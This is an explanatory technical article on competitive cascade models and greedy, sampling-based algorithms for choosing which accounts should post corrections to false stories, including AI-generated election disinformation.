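# Using competitive cascade models to decide where to place corrections against AI-generated disinformation

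## The placement problem and the model behind it

A competitive independent cascade model describes mathematically how two messages spread through one social network at the same time, passing from account to account with some probability. Computer scientists use such models to study false stories and their corrections. Someone who knows which accounts started a false story, and how likely each account is to pass it on, can use the model to calculate which accounts should receive the correction first.

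The theory is older than generative AI, and its equations don't depend on whether a person or a machine wrote the false story. But the people who write corrections now spend much of their time on machine-made material. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, reports in *What's the harm?* (2026) that AI-generated false content makes up nearly a quarter of everything it checks.

### Who places a correction, and what they decide

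Furutani, Akiyama and colleagues (2025) observe in *Network Prebunking Problem* that media outlets and expert organisations have traditionally done most of the correcting. Platforms have since joined them with tools such as Community Notes on X, where users write and rate notes on posts. He, Song and colleagues (2011) considered a wider range of correctors in *Influence Blocking Maximization in Social Networks under the Competitive Linear Threshold Model*: a company facing a damaging rumour, a political candidate, and public officials worried about health or safety. Election offices and state attorneys general also belong on that list. *Fingerlakes1.com* reported in *New York warns voters to verify AI-generated election claims before sharing* (2026) that New York's attorney general had told voters not to rely on realistic AI images or chatbot answers about the November election.

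Suppose a false story that polling stations will close early is already circulating, and an election office has time to ask only k accounts to post the correction. These accounts are the corrective seeds, and the office must choose them. People already make similar choices without mathematics. The Reuters Institute's *What fact-checkers in Central and Eastern Europe learnt* recommends that election fact-checkers work with local influencers, social workers and rural figures whom their communities trust.

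A platform could also suspend accounts or cut links between them. Furutani and colleagues treat that as a separate approach, which can annoy users and raises worries about censorship. The standard name for the correction problem, influence blocking maximization, is a little misleading, because the correction blocks disinformation by reaching people first, not by removing accounts.

### One message

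The independent cascade model in its basic form describes a single message. The network is a set of accounts with directed links between them, where a link from u to v means that v sees what u shares. Each link has a propagation probability, the chance that the message passes along it. Kempe, Kleinberg and Tardos (2015), in *Maximizing the Spread of Influence through a Social Network*, define the process in discrete steps:

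1. At step 0 a few accounts, the seeds, hold the message. All others are inactive.
2. An account that becomes active at some step gets a single chance to activate each neighbour that is still inactive. Each attempt succeeds with the probability on that link, whatever has happened before.
3. A neighbour whose activation succeeds becomes active at the next step and gets its own single chance with each of its neighbours. After a failure, the first account never tries that neighbour again.
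4. The process ends when a step brings no new activations.

An account with two active neighbours, each linked to it with probability 0.5, therefore adopts the message with probability 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. Once active, an account stays active and keeps the message it adopted.

### Two messages

Budak, Agrawal and El Abbadi (2011), in *Limiting the Spread of Misinformation in Social Networks*, extended the process to a "bad" campaign and a "good" one that responds to it. The false message starts from a rival seed set, S, and the correction from the set of corrective seeds, A. An account can now be inactive, hold the false message or hold the correction. Both messages get one chance to spread along each link. An account keeps the first message it adopts, so the correction can protect accounts from the false message but cannot change those that already hold it. The correction usually starts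 late, and Budak and colleagues represent this by starting it r steps after the false message, where r is the detection delay.

Because time moves in whole steps, both messages can reach an account at once, so the model needs a tie-breaking rule. Budak and colleagues let the correction win, although *Time-Critical Adversarial Influence Blocking Maximization* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2025) credits them with the opposite rule. He and colleagues let the false message win, arguing that people give more weight to negative information and that rumours are hard to fight. *Maximizing Influence in a Competitive Social Network* (Carnes, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2007), which studies a marketing version of the problem, breaks ties at random. *On Multi-Cascade Influence Maximization* (Tong, Wang and Dong, 2019) lets the rule differ from account to account, so that one person might follow a best friend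 and another the majority of their contacts. All of these rules are assumptions about behaviour, and the choice among them can change which seeds look useful.

The modeller also has to choose how to set the propagation probabilities. In the more general version that Budak and colleagues describe, each link has one probability for the false message and another for the correction. Their simpler version, the campaign-oblivious model, uses a single probability per link for both messages. They concede that it fits misinformation imperfectly, since they expect people to share good information more willingly. Later studies have often adopted it anyway, according to Furutani and colleagues, and the example below uses it too.

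### A small network

Take fourteen accounts. The rival seed, R, starts the false story.

- R links to A and B.
- A links to C, D and E.
- B links to F and G.
- H, a hub in a separate part of the network, links to five other accounts.

Every link has probability 0.5 for either message, both messages start at step 0, and the correction wins ties. (The letters here name single accounts. "Account A" is one of them, while A in a formula remains the whole set of corrective seeds.)

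Without a correction, the story reaches accounts A and B with probability 0.5 each. It must pass along two links in a row to reach C, D, E, F or G, so it reaches each of them with probability 0.25. The expected number of accounts that adopt the story, apart from R, is 2 × 0.5 + 5 × 0.25 = 2.25. The story cannot reach H or its five followers.

### What the corrector tries to maximise

Write σ(S, A) for the expected number of accounts that end up with the false message when it starts from S and the correction starts from A. With no correction at all the number is σ(S, ∅), where ∅ is the empty set. The problem is then to

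**choose a set A, with |A| ≤ k, that maximises σ(S, ∅) − σ(S, A).**

A cannot include accounts in S, which already hold the false message. The difference is the expected number of saved accounts, those that the correction keeps from adopting the false message.

This formula does not count how many people the correction itself reaches. A correction seeded at H saves nobody, because nobody near H was going to hear the story, even though H is the most influential account in the example by any ordinary measure. It has five links, and a message that starts there reaches 2.5 others on average. A corrector who picks accounts by follower count can make this mistake, though how often it matters in real networks is an empirical question.

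Shi and colleagues add a deadline to the objective, counting only adoptions before a time limit. This suits an election office, because misinformation that reaches a voter after the polls close can't change their vote. The objective can also weight accounts, as Kempe and colleagues do for a single message, so that a registered voter counts for more than a follower abroad.

### Settling the chances in advance

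σ is an expected value, averaged over a great many possible outcomes. Kempe and colleagues make these outcomes manageable by tossing all the coins before the process begins. For each link, a coin with the right bias decides whether the link is live, so that a message arriving there would pass, or blocked. The result is a live-edge graph. Tossing the coins early changes nothing, because each link gets at most one attempt. After the tosses, the process involves no more chance. A single message reaches exactly those accounts that its seeds can reach along live links, and it arrives at each account after as many steps as there are links in the shortest live path from a seed.

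The example has twelve links and so 2¹² = 4,096 live-edge graphs, all equally likely because every probability is 0.5. In one of them, only the links from R to A, from A to C and from B to F are live. The false story then reaches A and C but not F, because it never reaches B. Averaging R's reach over all 4,096 graphs gives 2.25 again.

When both messages have the same probability of crossing each link, a single coin toss per link decides whether it is live for both, and whether an account is saved depends on distances along live links. Shi and colleagues give a test for accounts that the false message would otherwise reach, assuming both messages start together. If the correction wins ties, an account is saved when some corrective seed is at least as close to it as the nearest seed of the false message. If the false message wins ties, the corrective seed must be strictly closer. For a late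 correction, Budak and colleagues add the detection delay to the correction's distance.

The false message cannot block the correction along its shortest path to an account. If a rival seed were closer than the corrective seed to any account on that path, it would also be closer to the account at the end, which the test has already ruled out.

A change to the example shows how much the tie-breaking rule can matter. If we add a link from H to account A, also with probability 0.5, and make H the only corrective seed, R and H are both one link away from account A.

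- If the correction wins ties, account A is saved whenever both links are live, which has probability 0.25. C, D and E are each saved with probability 0.125, because one more link must be live. The seed at H is worth 0.625 saved accounts.
- If the false message wins ties, the same seed is worth nothing.
- If a fair coin decides, it is worth half of 0.625, or about 0.31.

### Diminishing returns

Live-edge graphs also explain diminishing returns, the property on which most of the theory depends. In any one live-edge graph, each candidate seed has a list of accounts it would save by itself, and a group of seeds saves every account on at least one of its members' lists. A new seed therefore adds only the accounts on its list that no earlier seed has covered, and having more earlier seeds can only reduce that number or leave it unchanged. The same is true of the average over all live-edge graphs.

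Mathematicians call a function with this property submodular. If f(A) is the expected number of saved accounts, and A is contained in a larger set B, then for any further seed x

f(A ∪ {x}) − f(A) ≥ f(B ∪ {x}) − f(B).

In the example, C is worth 0.25 as the only corrective seed, because that is the probability that the false story reaches it. Once account A is a corrective seed, C adds nothing, because the story could reach C only through A. Diminishing returns also allow a seed to keep its full value when another is added, as happens with accounts A and B, which are on separate branches.

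Budak and colleagues discuss a case that seems to violate diminishing returns. Suppose the rival links to X and Y, and both link to Z. Guarding X alone can protect Z because the correction also spreads. If X adopts the correction in time and its link to Z is live, X passes the correction to Z, which adopts it no later than the false story could arrive through Y. If the correction did not spread, Z would need both X and Y guarded, and guarding only one would be useless. The argument requires that the correction can use any link the false story could have used, which the shared coin toss ensures. Under that condition, returns diminish, so a simple greedy algorithm that adds one seed at a time has a proven guarantee.

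### From marketing to misinformation

The placement problem began in marketing, where Pedro Domingos and Matthew Richardson asked which customers a company should win over first, for instance with free samples, so that word of mouth would persuade the rest. In 2003, Kempe, Kleinberg and Tardos recast this as an optimisation problem on explicit models of spread and gave the first efficient algorithms for it with proven guarantees. One of these models was the independent cascade, which Goldenberg, Libai and Muller had already studied in marketing.

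In 2007 Bharathi, Kempe and Salek extended the independent cascade model to several competing messages, as did Carnes and colleagues. The first paper avoided ties by giving every link a random, continuous delay, so that the probability of two messages arriving at the same instant is zero. In both papers, companies with rival products each wanted as many adopters as possible. In 2011 Budak and colleagues changed the aim to minimizing the number of adopters of the opposing message. Xinran He and colleagues named this problem influence blocking maximization the same year, but used a different model of spread, in which an account adopts a message once enough of its contacts have.

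The independent cascade version remains in use. *Network World Models as Environments for Algorithm Design on Complex Systems* (2026) uses it as a test problem for newly designed algorithms. In this problem, the correction starts at step 0 and wins ties.

### What the corrector has to know

To compute a placement, a corrector must supply five things besides the number of seeds, k, and any deadline.

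| Input | In the example | In practice |
|---|---|---|
| Graph | 14 accounts, 12 links | Who sees whose posts |
| Propagation probabilities | 0.5 on every link, for both messages | How likely each account is to take up what each contact shares |
| Rival seed set | R alone | Which accounts started the false story |
| Start times | Both at step 0 | How long the false story ran before the correction began |
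| Tie-breaking rule | The correction wins | What people do when both messages arrive together |

The corrector chooses k and the deadline. The five inputs in the table describe other people's behaviour and are entered in the formula as exact values. The assumption of a known rival seed set comes directly from marketing. Carnes and colleagues assume that a company knows its competitor's early adopters, "either through extensive market research or industrial espionage". A platform with complete sharing logs may know nearly as much about a story that a few accounts posted openly. Fact-checking groups and election offices work outside the platform and usually see far less.

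## Computing the seeds when everything is known

If a corrector knows all five inputs exactly, choosing the seeds is a computational problem. Finding the best set can take impractically long on a large network, but a simple greedy procedure provably comes close, and recent versions run in seconds.

### The rule for a saved account

Take one live-edge graph, with a single coin toss per link for both messages and ties going to the correction. Write d(x, w) for the number of links on the shortest live path from x to w. The false story, starting at R, would reach w at step d(R, w). A correction that starts r steps late at seed v could get there at step d(v, w) + r. The correction therefore saves w exactly when the false story would otherwise have reached it and some corrective seed v satisfies

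**d(v, w) + r ≤ d(R, w).**

If the rival has several seeds, d(R, w) is the distance from the nearest one.

If a corrective seed meets the condition, the correction reaches w in time by the same argument as before: a false story that cut off the correction on the seed's shortest path to w could also reach w first, which the condition rules out. Now suppose that no corrective seed meets the condition, and follow the false story along its shortest path to w. If the correction reached some account u on that path in time, some seed v would satisfy d(v, u) + r ≤ d(R, u). The remaining links from u to w add the same distance to both routes, so v would also meet the condition for w. No seed does, so the false story takes every account on the path, including w.

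Both halves depend on the shared coin toss. Budak and colleagues also studied a version in which people always accept the correction, so it crosses every link while the false story crosses only the live ones. They compared distances in the same way, but Simpson, Srinivasan and Thomo (2018), in *Reverse Prevention Sampling for Misinformation Mitigation in Social Networks*, found a gap in the argument. Suppose the correction can reach w only through u, and the false story reaches u first. Then u never passes the correction on. The false story's link from u to w may be blocked, so it reaches w much later by a detour. The correction is closer to w but cannot reach it. Simpson and colleagues call such accounts "obstructed" and exclude them from the count. With that repair, the always-accepted version still has diminishing returns, but the general version, in which the two messages have separate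 and arbitrary probabilities, does not.

### The example by hand

In the fourteen-account network, R links to A and B, A links to C, D and E, and B links to F and G. Every link has probability 0.5.

With no delay, a correction seeded at account A saves A if the story would have reached it, which has probability 0.5. It also saves C, D and E, each with probability 0.25, because A is one link from them and R is two. The expected number of accounts saved is 0.5 + 3 × 0.25 = 1.25. For account B, it is 0.5 + 2 × 0.25 = 1.0. For the hub H, it is still zero, despite H's five links.

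Delay changes these values abruptly.

| Correction starts at step | Seed at A | Seed at B | Seed at C | Seed at H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.25 | 1.0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.25 | 1.0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A delay of one step makes no difference here, because the correction reaches A at the same time as the false story and wins the tie. (If the false story won ties, every loss in the table would come one step sooner.) By step 2, seeding A is useless. Either A already holds the false story, which the correction cannot change, or R's only attempt has failed and A was never going to adopt it. The best remaining seeds are the outer accounts, each worth 0.25.

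That figure assumes a corrector who does not look at who has adopted the story so far. If the corrector can see that A has adopted it, C will adopt it too with probability 0.5, so a seed at C saves 0.5 accounts on average. A seed at C saves nothing if A has not adopted the story, because C is then safe anyway. A corrector with one seed who can see both A and B finds at least one of them infected with probability 0.75, and can then place the seed at the account below an infected one for a gain of 0.5. This saves 0.375 accounts on average, 50% more than the blind choice.

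### Placement as coverage

In a small tree, one can read the best seeds off the diagram. In a large network, the distance rule turns the search into a standard problem called maximum coverage. The items to cover are pairs, each made up of a live-edge graph and an account that the false story would reach in that graph. Each item's weight is the probability of its graph. A candidate seed covers the items whose accounts it would save under the distance rule. The expected number of saved accounts is the total weight of the items that at least one chosen seed covers.

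A second seed earns nothing for an item that the first already covers, so coverage has the diminishing returns described earlier. This property makes the greedy algorithm reliable. Let OPT be the largest expected number of saved accounts that any k seeds can achieve, and suppose the seeds that greedy has chosen so far save f. Adding all k seeds of the best placement would raise the total to at least OPT, a gain of at least OPT − f. With diminishing returns, the separate gains of those k seeds sum to at least as much, so one of them would add at least (OPT − f)/k by itself. Greedy takes the best seed on offer and gains no less. Each round therefore closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap, and after k rounds

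**saved by greedy ≥ [1 − (1 − 1/k)^k] × OPT.**

Chen and Wang (2026) state the bound in this form in *Efficient Influence Minimization via Source-Integrated Sampling*. The bound is 75% for two seeds and about 65% for ten, and it falls towards 1 − 1/e (about 63%) as the number of seeds, k, grows.

The greedy algorithm can do as badly as its bound allows. Suppose a false story is certain to reach eight accounts at step 1, and three outsiders could carry the correction to them in time. P links to accounts 1 to 4, Q to accounts 5 to 8, and T to accounts 1, 2, 5 and 6, with every link certain to work. Each outsider alone would save four accounts. If the algorithm picks T first, either of the others adds only two, for a total of six, whereas P and Q together would have saved all eight.

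Budak and colleagues show that always finding the best set is as hard as set cover, the classic problem of deciding whether k sets from a given collection together include every item. They build a network with one account per set and one per item. Each set's account links to the accounts of its items. The rival links to every item's account, and those links always transmit. Choosing k corrective seeds that save all the items then amounts to finding k sets that cover them, and nobody knows a fast method for solving set cover in general. Tong and Du (2019) note in *Beyond Uniform Reverse Sampling* that, assuming the standard conjecture P ≠ NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee more than 1 − 1/e of OPT on every network.

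### What the 63% refers to

The 63% guarantee is relative to the best placement of the same k seeds under the same inputs, not to the number of threatened accounts. In the example with a two-step delay, greedy finds the best single seed but saves 0.25 accounts out of an expected 2.25.

The strength of a percentage guarantee also depends on which accounts are counted. Tong, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *An Efficient Randomized Algorithm for Rumor Blocking in Online Social Networks*, count all accounts that end up without the false story, including those that were never in danger. In the example, an average of 10.75 of the 13 accounts besides R escape the story with no correction, and the best single seed raises this to 12. Doing nothing therefore achieves 90% of the optimum on this measure. For this reason, Tong and Du separate this objective from counting only the accounts that a correction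 saves. The best seeds are the same for both, but a percentage guarantee on saved accounts is stronger.

The guarantee also applies only to corrections that spread, not to removing accounts. Chen and Wang give a small network in which a rival links to a and b, each with probability 0.5. Both a and b link to t, and t links to u, all with probability 1. Removing b alone saves 1 account on average, but removing b after a saves 1.5 more, because the two removals together cut t off completely. Corrections in the same network have diminishing returns instead. Seeding one at a saves 2 accounts on average, because it reaches t and u before the false story does, and adding a second at b saves only 0.5 more. Removing both a and b therefore saves the same 2.5 accounts as seeding both. If only one intervention is possible, the best removal, at t, saves 1.5 accounts and the best correction saves 2.

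### The cost of simulating

The greedy algorithm uses the expected number of saved accounts for every candidate in every round. Calculating this number exactly is infeasible on large networks, so Budak and colleagues estimate it by simulating the spread 10,000 times for each candidate. If every candidate were simulated in every round, choosing ten seeds in one of their test networks, with 12,814 accounts, would require about 1.3 billion simulations. *Neural Influence Estimator* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives the algorithm's running time as about 16 hours for a network of some 6,000 accounts, which is too slow to counter a false story about polling hours.

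Because returns diminish, a candidate's gain can only shrink as seeds are added, so its gain from an earlier round is an upper limit on its current gain. If the leading candidate's recomputed gain exceeds every other candidate's earlier gain, the algorithm can select it without recomputing the rest. This "lazy" version of greedy picks the same seeds with far fewer evaluations, but each evaluation still takes thousands of simulations.

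### Working backwards from the victim

Reverse sampling avoids most of that work. Borgs and colleagues introduced it in 2014 for a single message, replacing the question of whom a given account can influence with the question of who could have influenced a given account. Tong and colleagues adapted it to corrections. With no delay and ties going to the correction, it works like this:

1. Pick an account w at random, leaving out the rival seeds.
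2. Toss the coin for every link that points to w. The accounts at the other end of the live links form the first layer back. Do the same for each of them to find the second layer, and so on.
3. Stop at the first layer that contains a rival seed. If the search runs out of accounts before finding one, the false story would not have reached w, and there is nobody to rescue.
4. Otherwise keep every account found so far, including w and excluding the rival seeds. By the distance rule, these are exactly the accounts that could have saved w on their own.
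5. Repeat many times, then run greedy on the collected sets. Choose the account that appears in the most sets, cross those sets out, and choose again.

If the false story wins ties, step 4 excludes the last layer. If the correction is r steps late, step 4 keeps only accounts that are at least r links closer to w than the rival is.

Suppose the first draw in the running example is C. The links from A to C and from R to A are each live with probability 0.5. If both are live, the search reaches R two layers back and keeps C and A. Account A also turns up in searches that start from D, E and A itself. It appears in a fraction (0.5 + 3 × 0.25)/13 of all samples, and multiplying by the 13 possible starting accounts gives its value of 1.25. H appears in no set because a search that passes through H never finds a rival.

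Reverse sampling saves time because the same collection of backward searches can be reused to score any set of seeds, while a forward simulation measures only one set. Tong and colleagues compared the two on an artificial network of 2,500 accounts with 20 rival seeds, 20 corrective seeds and a probability of 0.1 on every link. Reverse sampling took 0.31 seconds, using about 220,000 samples, and the greedy method with forward simulations took 99 minutes. On a network of 7,000 Wikipedia users, reverse sampling reached at least 98% of the greedy method's score, though that score includes accounts that were never at risk. It took 42 seconds on a YouTube network of 1.1 million accounts. Simpson and colleagues built a similar method for the always-accepted version and ran it on networks with more than 50 million links.

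However, starting from a random account wastes effort when the false story threatens only a small part of the network. In the running example, only 17% of backward searches would find the rival. Tong and Du therefore simulate the false story forward first, then search backwards only from the accounts it reached, keeping the coin tosses already made. Every search then yields a usable set, and the accounts most at risk come up most often. In one test with a one-second limit, this hybrid method saved more than 500 accounts, compared with 220 for uniform reverse sampling.

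### Adding a deadline

Shi and colleagues combine forward and reverse sampling in an algorithm called Bidirectional Influence Sampling, which also handles a deadline of τ steps. The forward part simulates the spread of the false story many times and records each account's susceptibility, which is how often the account adopts the story before the deadline. The reverse part searches backwards from randomly drawn accounts for at most τ steps and discards searches that do not reach a rival seed.

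The algorithm then trims each set of potential rescuers according to one of three tie-breaking rules:

- If the correction wins ties, it keeps accounts up to and including the rival's layer.
- If the false story wins, it keeps only the layers before that.
- If a fixed ranking of accounts decides, it keeps the earlier layers and adds those accounts in the rival's layer that outrank the rival seeds found there.

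Each set's weight is the susceptibility of the account where its search began. A candidate's score is the total weight of the sets that contain it. The algorithm picks the candidate with the highest score, removes the sets that contain it, recomputes the remaining candidates' scores, and repeats until it has k seeds.

Shi and colleagues prove that the objective has diminishing returns under all three rules. They also prove that, with high probability, the algorithm saves at least (1 − 1/e − ε)(1 − ψ) times the best possible number, where ε is the error allowed in the reverse part and ψ is the error allowed in the forward part. Allowing less error requires more samples. If ε and ψ are both 0.1, the guaranteed share is about 48%.

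The published pseudocode seems to count the same risk twice. It discards the searches that miss the rival, which already makes each account appear in proportion to its risk, and then also weights accounts by susceptibility. Taken literally, it would prefer a seed that protects one account certain to adopt the story over a seed that protects three accounts that each have an even chance of adopting it, although the first saves only 1 account and the second saves 1.5 on average. The guarantee would then not apply as it stands to the number of accounts saved. The measured results were close to those of the greedy algorithm, so either the effect was small on the test networks or the actual code differs from the pseudocode.

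Those tests used four networks, from 1,461 nodes to an Amazon network with 400,727. In the main comparison, the 100 best-connected accounts started the false story and the deadline was three steps. The algorithm beat its competitors under each tie-breaking rule, except on one network, where two much slower evolutionary search methods did about 2% better under two of the rules. Picking the accounts with the most links gave the worst results. The algorithm was up to three orders of magnitude faster than greedy according to the abstract, and at least three according to the results section. Greedy did not produce a result for the Amazon network.

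### Doing the work in advance

Chen and colleagues do most of the computation before the false story appears. They train a small neural network to predict how many accounts a given set of corrective seeds would save from a given set of rival seeds, using features such as how many neighbours each set has and how many threatened accounts lie closer to the correction. Lazy greedy then uses these predictions instead of simulations. On a map of 281,903 linked web pages, this method chose its seeds in 21 to 30 seconds. Tong and Du's hybrid sampling took 95 to 254 seconds to reach the same quality, and greedy with simulations had not reached it after 48 hours.

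The preparation takes a lot of computation, with 100,000 training examples per network and 1,000 simulations for each example. It is worthwhile only if the network and its probabilities stay much the same from one false story to the next. The 63% guarantee also no longer holds, because there is no limit on how wrong a prediction can be.

*Network World Models as Environments for Algorithm Design on Complex Systems* describes a coding agent that writes the placement algorithm and revises it after trials in a learned simulator. Across eight network tasks, including placing corrections, its algorithms matched or beat the strongest existing method in 138 of 141 settings.

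### How much the choice of seeds matters

A fast algorithm is only worth having if its seeds do better than ones chosen by a rule of thumb. Budak and colleagues compared greedy with three such rules on Facebook friendship networks from Santa Barbara and Monterey Bay, which had between 6,117 and 26,455 accounts. In each test a single account started the false story. The rules were:

- **Degree:** choose the accounts with the most links.
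- **Early infectees:** choose accounts that the false story should reach just as the correction starts.
- **Largest infectees:** choose accounts that would infect the most others if they adopted the story, leaving out those it should reach before the correction starts.

They measured delay as a share of the time the false story takes to finish spreading, and success as the share of accounts saved among those that would otherwise have adopted it.

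With a 20% delay and a correction that everyone accepts, a single seed saved 90–95%. This result depends more on the assumption that everyone accepts the correction than on where the seed was placed. The Santa Barbara network had about 14 links per account, so a correction that crosses every link spreads much faster than a false story that crosses only some. When both messages spread equally well, ten seeds saved about 72% at the same delay. All the methods did worse when the false story started from an account with at least 40 links, because the story had infected much of the network before the correction began.

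Longer delays hurt every method badly. When both messages spread equally well, the largest-infectees method stayed close to greedy at every delay. The degree rule did well after a short delay but poorly after a long one, because well-connected accounts and their neighbours are the most likely to hold the false story already. When people always accepted the correction, a 70% delay brought the degree rule's savings close to zero. Budak and colleagues considered greedy's advantage at long delays insignificant in that version, since no method saved many accounts.

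For an election office, this suggests that an early correction from popular accounts is better than a late one from perfectly chosen accounts. If the office is already late, it should look for accounts that the story has not yet reached and that would pass it on to many others. The largest infectees heuristic does this almost as well as the greedy algorithm with much less computation, but it still requires an estimate of where the story has spread.

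Simple rules may not do so well elsewhere. Budak and colleagues limit their conclusion to close-knit networks, and the networks they tested were small. On the YouTube network, Tong and colleagues found that choosing direct neighbours of the rival seeds, another simple rule, protected hardly anyone. The degree rule also came last in the tests by Shi and colleagues, even though the correction did not start late. Those tests allowed only three steps before the deadline, so a popular account far from the rival had no time to help.

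All of these comparisons use simulated spreading. The friendships in the Santa Barbara network were real, but no Facebook user saw either message. Budak and colleagues evaluated the greedy algorithm's seeds on cascades generated by the same model used to choose them.

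## When the guarantee fails

The greedy algorithm's 63% guarantee depends on diminishing returns. The main proof assumes that both messages cross each link with the same probability, that each side runs one campaign, and that the truth travels as fast as the false story. Dropping any of these assumptions can break the guarantee, even if the corrector knows every probability and every rival seed exactly.

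### Different probabilities for truth and falsehood

People may share a shocking false story more readily than a dull correction. Budak and colleagues showed with a small counterexample that returns need not diminish when the two messages have different probabilities of being passed on. This can happen in the earlier network, where the rival R links to X and Y, and both link to Z, if the false story crosses every link and the correction crosses none.

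- A corrective seed at X saves only X, because Z still adopts the false story from Y.
- A corrective seed at Y saves only Y, because Z still adopts it from X.
- Seeds at both save X, Y and Z, because no route to Z remains open.

Y is therefore worth one saved account by itself and two once X is in place.

The greedy algorithm scores candidates one at a time, so it can miss seeds that are valuable only in combination. Suppose X and Y share 100 followers instead of one, and R also links to two other accounts with one follower each. Seeds at X and Y would save 102 accounts. But a seed at X or Y alone saves only one account, while a seed at either of the other two saves two, so greedy picks those and saves four. As the number of shared followers grows, the ratio of greedy's result to the best possible result approaches zero, so no fixed percentage guarantee can hold.

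A correction that never spreads is an extreme case. Suppose instead that it crosses each link with probability q, while the false story still always crosses. A seed at X then also saves Z with probability q, because a correction that crosses the link reaches Z one step before the false story arrives from Y. That makes X worth 1 + q. The pair is still worth 3, so Y adds 2 − q after X, which is more than its own value of 1 + q whenever q is below 0.5. If the routes from X and Y to Z are L links long, returns increase whenever q^L is below 0.5. For routes of one or two links, this requires a correction much less contagious than the false story, but at seven links, returns increase even if the correction crosses each link 90% of the time.

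The guarantee holds in the two special cases already described, when people always accept the correction and when competing messages have the same probability of spreading on any given link. Furutani and colleagues also make the second assumption when they prove that warnings people receive before a false story starts have diminishing returns.

Whether the guarantee fails also depends on how the model treats repeated exposure. Xinran He and colleagues gave truth and falsehood separate strengths on every link and still proved that returns diminish. They could do so because they used a linear threshold model, in which an account adopts a message once the combined weight of the contacts sharing it passes a random threshold. This is mathematically equivalent to each account choosing in advance at most one contact from whom it would accept the false story and at most one from whom it would accept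 the correction.

In any one outcome, then, the false story has only one route to Z, and a correction that arrives first anywhere on that route saves Z. If X and Y each have a weight of 0.5 with Z, and the correction again does not spread, a seed at either one saves 1.5 accounts on average and the two together save 3, so the second seed adds as much as the first. In the cascade model, X and Y each get a separate chance to persuade Z, so the corrector has to block both routes. A correction that spreads less easily than the false story therefore breaks the guarantee if people respond to several contacts as the cascade model assumes, but not under the weighted alternative.

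### Several campaigns at once

A popular false story usually circulates in many versions. During the 2016 US election, for example, more than 20 articles on Facebook carried the false claim that Hillary Clinton had sold weapons to ISIS, and her supporters shared several different articles correcting it (Tong, Wu and Du, 2018, *On Misinformation Containment in Online Social Networks*). *Modeling Duelling Contagions of True and False Information* (2026) criticizes most models for studying misinformation in isolation, even though messages compete for users' limited attention.

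Tong, Wu and Du treat each article as a separate cascade with its own seeds. All cascades have the same probability of spreading across a given link and move at the same speed. Each account has its own ranking of the cascades and, when several arrive at the same step, adopts the one it ranks highest.

In this model, an extra corrective seed can help the false story spread. Imagine a network of seven accounts in which every link always works. A newspaper has already posted a correction, and a rival has posted the false story. An election office is considering adding its own correction, which either of two volunteers could post. The newspaper and both volunteers link to Dana, who links to Lee. The rival links to Sam, who also links to Lee. Dana prefers the office's correction to the newspaper's. Lee trusts the newspaper most, the false story second and the office least.

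| Step | The office does nothing | The office seeds one volunteer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dana adopts the newspaper's correction. Sam adopts the false story. | Dana receives both corrections and adopts the office's. Sam adopts the false story. |
| 2 | Lee receives the newspaper's correction and the false story, and adopts the correction. | Lee receives the office's correction and the false story, and adopts the false story. |
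| Accounts without the false story at the end | 5 | 4 |

These numbers come from Tong and colleagues' example. The office's correction reached Dana in time, but it displaced the only correction Lee would have believed. Seeding both volunteers also keeps four accounts free of the false story. Adding the first seed therefore reduces the number of protected accounts by one, while adding the second doesn't change it, which also violates diminishing returns. The office could have avoided the harm by asking the volunteer to share the newspaper's correction.

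Tong and colleagues also prove that this problem is very hard to approximate when the corrector wants to minimize the number of misled accounts. Assuming a conjecture somewhat stronger than P ≠ NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a result within a constant multiple of the minimum. They rule out even a factor that grows faster than any power of the logarithm of the number of candidate seeds.

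Part of this difficulty comes from measuring a placement by how many times the minimum number of accounts it leaves misled. If the best placement leaves almost nobody misled, missing a few accounts makes that multiple large, even with only two messages. But the proof also lets the corrector seed every candidate. With one correction and shared probabilities, the corrector would then use them all. In the proof, each candidate protects some accounts and exposes others, through the same displacement that misled Lee, so the corrector has to choose which candidates to leave out.

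Diminishing returns come back, and extra seeds stop doing harm, under any one of three conditions on the rankings:

- Every account ranks all the messages in the same order.
- Every account ranks every correction above every false story.
- Every account ranks every false story above every correction.

Under the last two conditions, accounts can still disagree about which correction is best. The example satisfies none of the conditions. Lee ranks the false story between the two corrections, and Dana ranks the corrections in the opposite order from Lee. If Dana shared Lee's ranking, she would keep the newspaper's correction and Lee would be safe from the false story.

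A common ranking is plausible when reputation decides which source people believe, as when ESPN contradicts an unknown account about basketball. It is less plausible in a contested election, where voters may disagree about whether to trust the election office.

This is consistent with the proof by Shi and colleagues that returns diminish under three tie-breaking rules. They assume one false story, one correction and shared probabilities, so a new corrective seed has no other correction to displace. Their third rule uses a ranking, but the ranking is the same throughout the network. The cases in which one side always wins ties also follow from the 2018 results if there is no deadline.

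### Bounding the objective from both sides

A corrector who cannot assume any of these conditions can still get a guarantee, though its strength varies from network to network. The method, called sandwich approximation, comes from Lu, Chen and Lakshmanan (2015), in *From Competition to Complementarity*. It places the true objective between two simpler ones that do have diminishing returns. Tong and colleagues apply it as follows, where f is the expected number of accounts that end up without a false story:

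1. Move every correction above every false story in each account's ranking, keeping the order within each group. This gives an upper bound, f⁺.
2. Move every false story above every correction instead. This gives a lower bound, f⁻.
3. Run the greedy algorithm three times, on f⁺, f⁻ and f itself.
4. Score the three resulting seed sets on f and keep the best.

Let U be the set that greedy finds for f⁺, and let O be the best possible set for f. Because f⁺ has diminishing returns, f⁺(U) is at least (1 − 1/e) × f⁺(O), and f⁺(O) is at least f(O). Multiplying by f(U)/f⁺(U) gives

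**f(U) ≥ [f(U)/f⁺(U)] × (1 − 1/e) × f(O).**

The corrector can estimate the ratio in brackets by simulation once the seeds are chosen. If the ratio is close to 1, the usual 63% guarantee nearly holds.

Tong and colleagues tested the method with three, five and ten cascades, giving each account a random ranking. The ratio was close to 1 throughout, and always above 0.9985 on a citation network of 34,546 papers. They explain that the trouble arises only when several messages reach an account at the same step. If that seldom happens, the problem behaves almost like the ordinary one.

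The ratio can be high even when corrections help few people, because f again includes accounts that were never at risk. On the citation network, a shortfall of 0.15% could amount to about 50 accounts. In one test on a Twitter network of 10,000 accounts, 20 well-chosen seeds reduced the number of misled accounts from 180 to 100. Without those seeds, f would already have been over 98% of its highest possible value.

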